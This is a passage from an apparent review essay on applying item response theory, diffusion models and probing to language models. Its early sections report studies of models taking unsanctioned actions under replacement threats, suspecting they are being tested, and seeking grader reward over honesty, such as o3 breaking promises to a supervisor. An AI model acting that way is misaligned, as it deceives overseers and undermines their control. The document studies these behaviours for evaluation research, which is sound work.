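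More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, although individual models varied a great deal. The effect was particularly large for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, and much of it came from one environment, in which a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase. These models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification, which counted as unsanctioned because the decision could not wait. A careful assistant might do the same, so greater sensitivity to conflict doesn't necessarily mean worse motives.

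Whether an unsanctioned action would work had little effect on whether the models took it. This feature is the closest to the comparison in the shutdown example, and the result is some evidence that the models were not choosing actions mainly for their consequences. However, the models may have missed the subtle signs that an action would fail, and the researchers did not measure whether the models expected it to work.

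Some models also said they suspected they were being tested. The Claude 4.5 models said so most often, and goal conflicts and threats made these remarks more likely. A model that suspects it is being tested may act differently in real work.

### Circular analysis

The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of the environments, so they had to revise them until it appeared. This creates a risk of circular analysis, in which researchers use the same behaviour both to design a test and to draw conclusions.

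Suppose a researcher writes twenty versions of a scenario in which a model faces replacement. The model misbehaves 5% of the time in every version, and the threat of replacement has no effect. If the researcher runs each version twenty times, there is a 79% chance that the model will misbehave in three or more runs of at least one version, a rate of at least 15%. If the researcher then keeps that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5%, and the threat will seem to have caused the difference.

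More runs would expose this error, but not every form of the problem. Some wording may really provoke the model, but only in combination with the threat text present when the researcher chose that wording. Removing any other paragraph might have lowered the rate just as much.

Järviniemi and colleagues tried to prevent this by testing each revision on random combinations of features and randomly chosen language models. They looked for revisions that raised the average rate of misbehaviour, rather than the rate in the one situation where they most expected it. They also preregistered their research questions and analysis plan.

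The protection was incomplete. To see more unsanctioned behaviour, the researchers included a goal conflict in 75% of runs and a threat of replacement in 50%. They therefore tested revisions more in those conditions, which could exaggerate the conditions' effects. They do not consider this a major problem, but they are less sure that the results apply to ordinary use, because they still designed the environments to produce misbehaviour.

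### From sensitivities to decisions

Järviniemi and colleagues call their method behaviourist. It measures how behaviour changes with the situation, but does not explicitly model what a language model believes about its situation, what it expects its actions to achieve, or which outcomes it is acting towards. They conclude that the study provides no direct evidence on whether instrumental convergence explains misbehaviour. Without a model of the decision, it is also unclear which features should count as strategic.

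The study lacks a utility equation like the one for polite speech. Such an equation for self-preservation might multiply the weight on staying in operation by the chance that an action will prevent replacement. If the action can't work, the product is zero, and the threat of replacement should have no effect. The study's equation can't express this prediction because it adds the effect of the threat to the effect of whether the action would work, so a threat that doubles the odds of the action when it would work also doubles them when it wouldn't.

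With explicit models of decision-making, researchers could test such predictions in environments not used to fit the models. If a model based on self-preservation predicted behaviour there better than one based on following instructions, that would be some evidence for it. Working out what each model predicts in a complicated scenario is laborious, but Järviniemi and colleagues think language models could increasingly do it. They also suggest studying more common, ambiguous behaviour instead of rare and serious violations. The need to design environments that could accommodate all twelve features was the main limit on how many different scenarios they could include.

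### Teaching a model that its grader and developers disagree

A model may be honest because its developers want honesty, or because it expects honest answers to earn a high score. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same behaviour as long as the grader (whatever scores or monitors the model) rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to separate them. It defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

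The obvious test for reward-seeking is to state in the prompt that the grader wants something else, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives an example of a model that decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents about trivial preferences in programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of a language model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks and the developers prefer single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents never showed AI models acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is

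grader gap = rate of double quotation marks in the first copy − rate in the second copy

If a model uses double quotation marks 80% of the time out of habit, the rate will be 80% in both copies and the gap will be zero. If it follows the grader, the rates might be 90% and 30%, a gap of 60 percentage points. If it follows the developers, the gap will be negative.

The researchers taught the model that the grader and the model's developers had opposite preferences, because a model taught only the grader's preference might infer that its developers share it. In early trials, they had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that a fictional European law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

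To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had started out favouring the grader. The method also detected a change in a model that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests. On one style preference, that model's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

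They then tested OpenAI's o3 at four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. The gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

A version with higher stakes set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

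| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and about 68 late in training. One late-stage copy broke its promise only 9% of the time, so an ordinary honesty test of that copy would have been reassuring. The effect of the swap shows that its honesty depended largely on what it believed about its grader.

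The evidence of an increase comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The measurement also requires retraining the model, which might change more than the intended beliefs. A small gap is particularly hard to interpret because a model may have learned the documents without recalling them during a task. This caveat applies to the negative result with Olmo 3.

Even a large gap doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid retraining and protect some other goal. Either kind of model will side with the grader while the grader is watching, but one protecting another goal has no reason to continue once the grader can no longer affect it.

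## Why a good fit to behaviour does not identify a mechanism

A model that seeks its grader's approval and a model that only avoids retraining behave alike while the grader is watching. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination: the same evidence fits more than one explanation. The problem also applies to abilities, traits, utilities and learning rates, because researchers infer all of them from behaviour.

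The problem is easy to forget when a description fits well. A tempting argument goes as follows:

1. A latent description fits the system's behaviour.
2. It fits better than its rivals.
3. The system therefore contains what the description names.

In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) ask when a language model that behaves like people can help to explain human thought, and conclude that a fit to behaviour is not enough. The same is true when researchers use a theory of human thought to explain a language model.

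### Fits and rivals

A latent-trait model can fit test results perfectly even when the people tested have no such trait. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, recall a demonstration from 1978 that treated coin tosses as answers to a test. If 1,000 people each toss ten fair coins and heads counts as correct, the results fit the Rasch model exactly, with every ability equal to every difficulty. About 55 people will get at least eight heads by chance, and a researcher who estimated each person's ability separately would rate them highly. The mistake would show up only if the same people tossed new coins, when they would average five heads out of ten.

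Even when respondents differ, very different descriptions can fit equally well. The one-factor model of mathematics, programming and law scores treats the factor as continuous. Suppose instead that language models come in two equally common types, with factor values of exactly +1 and −1. With the same loadings, the correlations are the same, so factor analysis can't distinguish two types from a continuous ability. Borsboom and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, a researcher who uses only averages, variances and correlations can't distinguish the Big Five personality factors from a "Big Six" set of personality types. The full distribution of scores could separate the two descriptions, because with two types, mathematics scores would cluster around two values, with few in between.

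Beating rival descriptions is better evidence than fitting well, but a comparison can only pick the best of the descriptions the researcher included. An overall measure of fit may also hide a failure on the few choices that distinguish the theories. Suppose a player makes 200 choices between slot machines, and only ten come just after a long winning streak ends, when slow learning and win-stay, lose-shift make opposite predictions. A description that correctly predicts 90% of the other choices but none of these ten is still right 85.5% of the time. Shah and colleagues therefore give special weight to the conditions that distinguish the theories, and want a description to explain related results from several experiments.

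When two descriptions make identical predictions about everything the researcher records, collecting more of the same data won't help.

### Two processes with the same accuracy

The diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick choices between two options, assumes that a respondent accumulates noisy evidence before deciding. The evidence starts midway between two boundaries, one for each answer, and drifts towards the correct boundary at an average rate v, with random movements in both directions. The respondent answers when the evidence reaches either boundary. The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution, because the respondent waits for more evidence when a is larger.

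To find the chance of a correct answer, imagine that the evidence moves in small, equal steps, each of which is r times as likely to go towards the correct boundary as away from it. Every path that ends at the correct boundary has a mirror image that ends at the wrong one. If the correct boundary is k steps from the start, the path to it contains k more steps in the likelier direction than in the other, so it is r^k times as probable as its mirror image. The odds of a correct answer are therefore r^k. As the steps shrink, and with the noise scaled so that its variance grows by 1 per unit of time, r^k becomes e^(av). The chance of a correct answer is then

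P(correct) = σ(av)

If the rate of evidence v is ability minus difficulty, θ − b, this is the two-parameter formula of item response theory. Francis Tuerlinckx and Paul De Boeck proved the connection in 2005, and van der Maas and colleagues developed it in *Cognitive psychology meets psychometric theory* (2011). The parameter a is a question's discrimination in item response theory and the respondent's caution on that question in the diffusion model.

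A respondent can produce the same curve without accumulating evidence. Suppose it forms a single noisy impression of the gap between its ability and the question's difficulty, and answers correctly if the impression is above zero. If the noise is logistic with scale 1/a, the chance of a correct answer is again σ(a(θ − b)). A table of right and wrong answers therefore can't show which of these processes produced it, however many respondents and questions it covers.

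The processes do differ in their predictions for other experiments. In the diffusion model, when ability is below the difficulty, evidence drifts towards the wrong answer, so more caution makes errors more likely. With a drift rate of v = −0.5, raising caution, a, from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of success from 38% to 27%. That could happen with a trick question, but it is an odd description of someone who doesn't know the answer.

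### Decision time as a second measurement

The diffusion model also predicts how long decisions take. The evidence moves at an average rate v, so in the mean decision time, T, it travels an average distance of vT. It finishes a/2 from the start in the correct direction with probability P, and a/2 in the wrong direction otherwise. Setting the two distances equal gives

T = a(2P − 1) / (2v)

Here are four respondents, with time in arbitrary units:

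| Respondent | a | v | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty, with strong evidence | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Cautious, with weak evidence | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Cautious, with strong evidence | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Very cautious, with weak evidence | 4 | 0.5 | 88% | 3.05 |

The top two respondents are equally accurate, but one takes four times as long. If the diffusion model is right, accuracy and mean decision time together determine both the boundary separation a and the drift rate v.

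In practice, a response time also includes reading the question and pressing a key. If these took the hasty respondent 0.69 units longer than the cautious one, the two respondents' average response times would match. The researcher would then need the spread of the times to tell them apart, which would still be four times as large for the cautious respondent.

*The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2019) tested how well researchers can infer from people's response time data what changed between two experimental conditions. Seventeen teams analysed 14 data sets without knowing what the experimenters had changed. The conditions could differ in the ease of the task, the respondents' caution, their bias towards one answer, or the time they spent on things other than deciding. The teams reached broadly similar conclusions with a variety of methods, although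 their choice of method did affect the results, and many simple methods were as accurate as complex ones. This supports interpreting model parameters as measures of ease and caution. It is weaker evidence for any particular process, because teams that assumed different processes often agreed.

Response times can also rule out a process. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, describes an experiment Saul Sternberg published in 1969, in which people saw a list of numbers and then said whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long whether it had or not. If they had searched the list one number at a time and stopped at a match, they would have answered faster when the number was there, so Sternberg concluded that they went through the whole list every time. But they might have compared the test number with all the entries at once, with each comparison taking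 longer when the list was longer, and answered only after the last comparison finished. The response times are evidence against a search that stops at a match, but they are consistent with both kinds of complete search.

### Reasoning length in place of response time

The time a language model takes to answer depends on the hardware and on how many other users there are, so researchers have turned to the length of its written reasoning. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, add this length to item response theory. Their model has two equations:

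P(correct) = Φ(aθ + b)

log(length) = ω − φτ + error

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and here a higher b means an easier question. A respondent that writes little has a high latent speed, τ. ω is the amount of reasoning a question usually draws out, and φ is how strongly the length depends on speed. A correlation, ρ, between ability and speed across respondents links the two equations. If ρ is zero, length adds nothing to the ability estimate.

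Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 open language models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. They counted each model as a separate respondent under each of two prompt formats, which left 138 respondents after exclusions. Ability correlated strongly with longer responses on every set, and more strongly on harder sets. In a test on the three harder sets, including response length reduced the average error in predicting held-out answers from 0.269 to 0.183.

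Length is therefore useful for prediction, but including it means that writing more can raise a model's ability estimate. On one set of 30 problems, a version of Qwen3 that solved 14 ranked above another version that solved 15 because it wrote more, averaging 5,922 tokens against 5,168. Counting length in this way makes sense only if longer reasoning indicates ability in the model being tested. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models may reason at length and still be wrong.

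They don't commit to any mechanism, and the diffusion model shows why this is wise. In the table above, doubling either the rate of evidence or the caution raises the cautious, weak-evidence respondent's accuracy from 73% to 88%. But doubling the rate of evidence shortens the decision time from 0.92 to 0.76, while doubling the caution lengthens it to 3.05. If reasoning length were decision time, the strong negative correlation would suggest that the abler language models were mainly more cautious. But developers often train models both to solve harder problems and to reason for longer, which could produce the same correlation without any accumulation of evidence.

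Evidence is mixed on whether the length of a model's reasoning is comparable to human response time. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites a study of seven reasoning tasks in which the length of models' reasoning correlated with people's average response times, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.89. Question length could explain such correlations, because long questions take longer to read and may also prompt longer answers. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for question length and still found a highly significant correlation for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. These results suggest that some of the same questions are hard for both people and language models, but, as the 2025 paper notes, they do not establish that the two use similar algorithms.

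Other experiments show that length also depends on style. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that reasoning about school mathematics problems was much longer when it began with "Okay" or "Alright" than when it began with "To" or "First". The difference persisted when the researchers forced the model to start its reasoning on each problem with each of the four words, so differences in difficulty between problems can't explain it. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) used small networks trained from scratch on records of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. The length of the records these networks produced was only loosely related to the complexity of the problem.

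Each token requires another pass through the network, so reasoning length measures how much computation the model used, but not how much the answer needed. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that a network's internal state can contain information about the answer before the written reasoning begins. Reasoning length can help identify hard questions, but using it as decision time in the diffusion model risks mistaking a wordy style for caution.

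### Whether latent variables exist

Even if a description beats every plausible rival on every available measurement, people still disagree about whether its latent variable is real. Realists hold that the variable exists independently of the test and causes the answers. Instrumentalists treat it as a useful summary, and sceptics regard it as an artefact of the test.

Borsboom and colleagues argue for realism about latent variables from how researchers use them. An estimate of ability can be wrong only if ability has a true value. An adaptive test gives respondents different questions but reports their abilities on one scale, which makes sense only if ability is separate from any particular set of questions. In the equations, the answers also depend on the ability. Socioeconomic status, by contrast, depends on the things used to measure it, since a higher salary raises a person's status.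 An average over several benchmarks is more like socioeconomic status, because it goes up only when the scores do. This argument shows that researchers who use the standard models are committed to a real variable, but as Borsboom and colleagues stress, a good fit does not establish that the variable exists.

Instrumentalists can point to successful predictions. An evaluator can recover a language model's score on a whole safety benchmark from ten well-chosen questions, and can use a few dimensions to predict its scores on tests it hasn't taken. Neither requires knowing what causes the correlations or deciding whether they reflect one factor or two types. Borsboom and colleagues repeat the usual objection that instrumentalism doesn't explain why the predictions succeed. This matters in practice for AI because, if developers change how they train models, an evaluator who doesn't know why the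 old predictions worked can't tell whether they will still work.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from changing the test. Apparent differences in personality between language models largely disappear on questionnaires with equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-scored items, and fitted attitudes to risk change when a list of past payouts replaces stated probabilities. If a variable changes whenever the test does, the simplest conclusion is that it is a property of the test. The extreme form of this view, called operationalism, defines each latent variable by the procedure that measures it. Borsboom and colleagues object that a three-question test could then never measure a single variable, because any two of its questions would already define a different one.

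Some latent variables have better support than others. An ability that predicts success in new formats and on new material has passed a test that most of the personality scores failed, so it is less likely to be an artefact. However, many small skills, as Thomson proposed, could also produce successful predictions without any single underlying ability.

### From a population to one system

Like a general factor, an ability may explain only the differences between respondents, even if it is real. Borsboom and colleagues consider the claim that Einstein would have scored lower on an intelligence test if he had been less intelligent. They argue that a standard latent variable model supports this claim only as a comparison between Einstein and other people. The data contain no variation in Einstein's own intelligence, so they can't show how it affected his score.

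The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued in 2015 that a latent variable that is a cause must act within individuals. In a reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. If Weinberger is right, a researcher who calls an ability a cause is making a claim about each respondent, and differences between respondents can't support that claim on their own.

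Part of this problem is easier to study in language models than in people. Suppose 60 language models have the same estimated ability, and 42 of them solve a particular question. Each may have a 70% chance of solving it, or 42 may always solve it and 18 always fail. Item response theory allows both interpretations. A researcher who wanted to distinguish the two in people would have to ask each person the question many times and wipe their memory in between. With a language model, the researcher only has to start a new conversation each time.

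Repeated answers from each system would show whether the 70% describes each system or only the group, but not what inside a system produces its answers.

### Functional accounts and mechanisms

A cognitive model usually explains a capacity by dividing it into simpler ones. Planning a van's route, for example, might consist of listing possible next stops, adding up distances and comparing the totals. Philosophers call this functional analysis and disagree about how it relates to mechanisms.

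Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a functional analysis is an incomplete description of a mechanism. According to Piccinini's summary, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, it leaves out some of the structure, and adding that structure turns it into a full mechanistic explanation. This view is appealing because some part of the system has to do the adding and comparing that a functional analysis describes. An account that never identifies those parts is incomplete, and by searching for them researchers can discover that the account is wrong.

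Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues instead that a cognitive model can be a good explanation even if its components do not correspond to parts of the system. He distinguishes how strongly the evidence supports a model from how accurately and in how much detail the model represents the system. A functional analysis can go from a mere possibility to a well-confirmed account without naming any parts, provided that there is independent evidence for each simpler capacity it proposes. If a child's ability to divide depends on multiplying and adding, researchers can test multiplication and addition separately. Similarly, a language model that plans good routes but can't add distances probably doesn't plan by adding them.

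Rumana suggests that the answer depends partly on what needs explaining. Saying that Sternberg's participants checked the whole list is enough to explain why they took equally long with and without a match. But the parts also matter when explaining everything that contributed to one person's answer on one occasion, and on this point she sides with Piccinini and Craver.

The dispute affects how researchers should interpret a failed search. If a network plans as if it looks five stops ahead, but nobody can find a look-ahead depth inside it, that is evidence against the cognitive model on Piccinini and Craver's view. On Weiskopf's view, the model may still explain the network's planning, because a look-ahead depth might describe what the whole network does without being stored anywhere in it. On either view, a good fit alone does not show that the network contains such a quantity.

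### Four questions for evidence from inside a network

To claim that a fitted variable is part of a mechanism, a researcher needs evidence from the network's internals. Four questions help to judge that evidence:

1. Can a probe decode the variable from the activations?
2. Does changing the variable change behaviour as the cognitive model predicts?
3. Is the effect specific to the behaviour that the variable is supposed to control?
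4. Does the variable carry the effect in the original task?

Suppose prospect theory fits a language model's choices between gambles, with a loss aversion of 2, so that losses count double. If this weight is always 2 and value is proportional to money, the weighted size of each loss is twice the loss in dollars, which the prompt gives. A probe that predicts the weighted loss from the activations may therefore be detecting only the dollar amount, so its success would not show that the network represents loss aversion. A better test would use prompts that change the fitted loss aversion while the gambles stay the same, and check whether the probe's predictions change to match.

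If the researcher then steers the language model towards a loss aversion of 1, its choices should change in ways the researcher can calculate in advance. For example, the model should start to accept a coin toss that wins $30 or loses $20, which it would refuse when it weighs losses twice as heavily as gains.

The model might also start accepting gambles because the steering makes it agree to everything. If the steering affects only loss aversion, the model's choices between two gains should stay the same, since loss aversion has no role in them, and its ability to add should not change either. Steering by the same amount in a random direction should not have the same effect on gambles with losses.

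Even a specific effect may involve a route that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a prompt that urges caution lowers the share of gambles the model accepts from 60% to 40%. To test whether this effect normally goes through the internal variable, a researcher can give the model the prompt while holding the variable at its value without the prompt. If acceptance stays at 60%, the variable carries the whole effect. If acceptance falls to 45%, the variable carries only a quarter of the effect, and the rest reaches the model's choices in some other way.

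## Finding fitted variables in a model's activations

Item response theory gives every question a difficulty and every language model an ability. Researchers can use a probe to look for difficulty inside a network, but not ability, because training a probe requires a variable that changes between inputs and a network's ability is the same for every question. Several teams have therefore looked for difficulty, usually in the activations just before the model begins its answer. Finding it would answer only the first of the four questions about evidence from inside a network, which is whether a probe can decode the variable.

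### Human difficulty and a model's own success

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes to predict the difficulty of questions from the activations of 60 language models. For questions from American mathematics competitions, whose difficulties were estimated by IRT from students' results, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the estimated difficulties (1 would mean a perfect ordering). For the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, whose difficulties were estimated from other language models' results, the best correlation was only 0.58. The two sets also contained different questions, which might explain the gap.

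In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained some probes to predict how hard students found a question and others to predict how often the network would solve it, using the same competition questions for both. For comparison, they made both predictions from the frequencies of the words in the question alone. GPT-OSS-20B appears three times in the table because it has three settings for how much it reasons.

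| Rank correlation with | Predicted from | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | Activations | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty | Words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's own success rate | Activations | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's own success rate | Words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

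In every column, human difficulty is easier to decode from the activations than the model's own success, but it is also much easier to predict from the question's words alone. The activations predict human difficulty better than the words do by 0.09 to 0.15, and the model's own success by 0.15 to 0.19. The wording of the question therefore explains much of why human difficulty is easier to decode.

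The success rates for GPT-OSS are also noisy, because the researchers estimated them from only five attempts per question. If the true rate is 80%, all five attempts will succeed about a third of the time, and three or fewer will succeed about a quarter of the time. No probe can predict this variation. The Qwen models had fifty attempts per question, but their own success was still harder to decode than human difficulty.

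With more reasoning, the correlation for activations falls from 0.58 to 0.40, and the correlation for words falls by about as much. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that a model's success becomes less accessible in its activations as it reasons more. But GPT-OSS solves most of the questions by then, and the few remaining differences may be harder to predict from anything.

The two kinds of probe seem to pick up different information. A probe trained on a model's own success predicted its failures better than human difficulty did. Human difficulty describes how hard students find a question, and a network could have learned this from text without using it to solve problems. That information may still affect what the model does. GPT-OSS wrote longer reasoning for questions students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably, although this is only a correlation.

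Predicting success is useful whether or not the network uses the information. The researchers used their probes to choose between five combinations of model and reasoning setting for each problem in the mathematics test MATH. This matched the accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. The probes predicted success less well on other tests. For GPT-OSS at its highest reasoning setting, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.86 on new MATH problems but 0.69 on GSM8K. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5.

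In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find which attention heads supply the probe with information about difficulty. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. In Qwen2.5-7B, some heads in the last layer raised the probe's prediction for hard problems, and others lowered it for easy ones. When the researchers doubled the output of the first group and cut that of the second to a tenth, the predicted difficulty of the easiest problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8.

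That result was almost guaranteed, because they had chosen the heads for their effect on the same probe, so they repeated the test with a separately trained probe and compared the chosen heads with random ones. Adjusting Qwen's chosen heads towards "easy" lowered the predicted difficulty by 0.14, but adjusting random heads lowered it by 0.37. In a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the chosen heads lowered it by 0.65 and random heads by only 0.07. The evidence that particular heads carry information about difficulty therefore depends on the model.

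### What else a probe may be reading

A probe can pick up something that merely varies with its target, and it can also learn to compute a variable that the network never computes. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a comparison.

One comparison is the control task, introduced by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels. If the probe does almost as well on these as on the real labels, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to learn. The gap between the two accuracies is called selectivity.

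Tests with random labels do not rule out that a probe relies on the wording of the question, so researchers also compare probes with predictions made from the text alone. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), probes sorted questions into six levels of cognitive complexity with 90% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. Word frequencies alone gave 73%, about three-quarters of the improvement over guessing. A harder test uses questions whose wording suggests the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that identify the capabilities a request requires. On 220 misleading requests, probes on a Llama model were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for methods that used only the text.

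Activations sometimes add very little to predictions of whether an answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that they improved on features of the prompt by about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the noise. The paper suggests that the network need not represent whether an answer is correct, because correctness also depends on the world. The model itself determines whether it refuses a question, so something inside the network must encode refusal.

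If researchers suspect that a probe might rely on a particular cue, they can remove that cue from the activations before training. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) did this for prompt length, which partly predicts whether a model will solve a programming task. For each of the 2,560 numbers in an activation, the study fitted a straight line predicting the number from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction. This removes only the linear effect of length, so a curved relationship could remain.

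Another control is needed when a probe is supposed to detect how an attempt is going. Suppose a model makes the same number of attempts at two problems and solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%. A probe that recognises only which problem it is looking at will have an AUROC of 0.90 over all the attempts. Among attempts at a single problem, its AUROC will be 0.50, because it gives them all the same score. In general,

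overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem. With only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the overall figure contains no information about individual attempts.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) uses this equation to reassess claims that a model's activations reveal the outcome of its reasoning almost as soon as it starts. A close reconstruction of one published probe, applied after four tokens, had an AUROC of 0.849 across all problems but 0.496, about chance, when comparing answers to the same problem. A measure of problem difficulty that used no information from the reasoning reached 0.873 on 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1. Bulut doesn't rule out that activations could predict the outcome within a problem in larger models or later in the reasoning.

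Even a signal that separates right from wrong attempts at the same problem may be visible in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of attempts at the same question, one right and one wrong. A probe that read the activations after 48 tokens picked the right attempt in 71% of 237 pairs, but a method that used only the words in those 48 tokens picked it in 76%.

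Difficulty probes need the comparison with text but not the comparison within problems, since they are meant to distinguish one problem from another.

### Two planning abilities

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted two abilities to language models' answers and then looked for signs of both in the models' activations. The 1,040 questions, 130 for each of eight tasks, were about small worlds with fixed rules, such as one in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. Models from three families (Qwen, Gemma and Granite) answered directly, after written reasoning, or as agents that kept notes in files. Each combination of model and method counted as a respondent.

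The researchers chose a noncompensatory model with two abilities, which multiplies the chances of success on each to get the chance of solving a task. The first ability, which they call operational reasoning, matters most in tasks such as finding a plan's first rule-breaking step or stating what an action changes. The second, structural enumeration, matters most in tasks that require a survey of everything that could happen. These include finding a fact that can never become true, an action that can never become possible, or a landmark, which is a fact that every successful plan must make true at some point.

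Plan-checking questions have average difficulties of 1.51 and −1.64 on the two dimensions, and landmark-finding questions have average difficulties of −0.71 and 0.64. A respondent with abilities of 2 and 0 would therefore have a 52% chance of success on a typical plan-checking question and a 32% chance on a typical landmark question. Raising the first ability to 4 would increase the plan-checking chance to 77% but the landmark chance only to 34%, because the second ability limits success on the landmark question.

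This is roughly how the language models differed. Larger models had much more of the first ability but about the same amount of the second. Written reasoning raised the first by 1.81 on average and lowered the second by 0.39.

The names of the abilities don't fit every task. Listing all the actions that are possible right now counts as an operational task, but its difficulty on the second dimension is 1.06, higher than that of finding a landmark or an unreachable fact. It requires a complete list, though not a search through future states. Naming an action that can never become possible has by far the highest difficulty on the second dimension, but the models solved only about 3% of those questions, so the task was too hard to be informative.

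### One dimension or two

Huang and colleagues chose two dimensions because that model had the lowest AIC and BIC. Their BIC result depends on an unusual sample size. The AIC's penalty is 2 for each parameter and the BIC's is ln(n), so the two printed values reveal the sample size, n. For the one-dimensional model, which has 1,089 parameters,

ln(n) − 2 = (21,459.5 − 21,244.7) / 1,089 = 0.197

This makes n equal to 9, and the values for two dimensions give the same answer. Nine was the number of language models in the original analysis, but each of them counted as three respondents, and the 27 respondents gave 28,080 answers. Recalculating the BIC with those numbers reverses the result:

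| Sample size | BIC, one dimension | BIC, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 9, as printed | 21,460 | 21,408 |
| 27 respondents | 22,656 | 23,801 |
| 28,080 answers | 30,221 | 38,931 |

The one-dimensional model has the lower BIC for any sample size of ten or more. The two-dimensional model has the lower AIC, which doesn't depend on sample size. Neither criterion suits this fit well, because the researchers used priors to restrain extreme values, so the number of parameters overstates how flexible the models are.

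Predictions of held-out answers are a better guide, and they favour two dimensions. The error fell from 0.357 with one dimension to 0.325 with two, which means the typical probability given to the actual result rose from 70% to 72%. Three and four dimensions did very slightly better. The held-out answers came from respondents and questions that also appeared in the fit, so the test does not show how well the second dimension would predict a new language model's answers.

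The researchers also infer that one ability can't make up for the other, because a compensatory model with two dimensions was hardly better than a one-dimensional model. But their compensatory model adds the two abilities with the same weights on every question, so its predictions depend only on the sum. Since the sum is a single number, this is the one-dimensional model in another form. A fair comparison would need a compensatory model in which some questions depend more on the first ability and others on the second.

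### Looking for the planning abilities inside the network

In one test, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen models a proposed answer and trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, while the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time. In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong. The researchers call these cases externalisation failures, meaning that the activations contained the information but the model's judgement did not reflect it.

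The results give little support to the interpretation that externalisation failures are cases of unexpressed knowledge. If the probe's and the model's judgements were unrelated, the probe would be right and the model wrong in 0.66 × 0.50, or 33%, of cases. The probe also had the advantage of being trained on proposed answers labelled as valid or invalid. If the model did have unexpressed knowledge, externalisation failures should respond differently to help than cases where both the probe and the model were wrong. But when the researchers later supplied evidence in the prompt, the two groups improved at about the same rate, 12% and 14%.

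A second set of probes, described in an appendix, tried to predict each question's two fitted difficulties. The researchers trained these probes on seven of the eight tasks and tested them on the eighth, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising a task it had seen. The table shows the mean squared error over both difficulties:

| Prediction from | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
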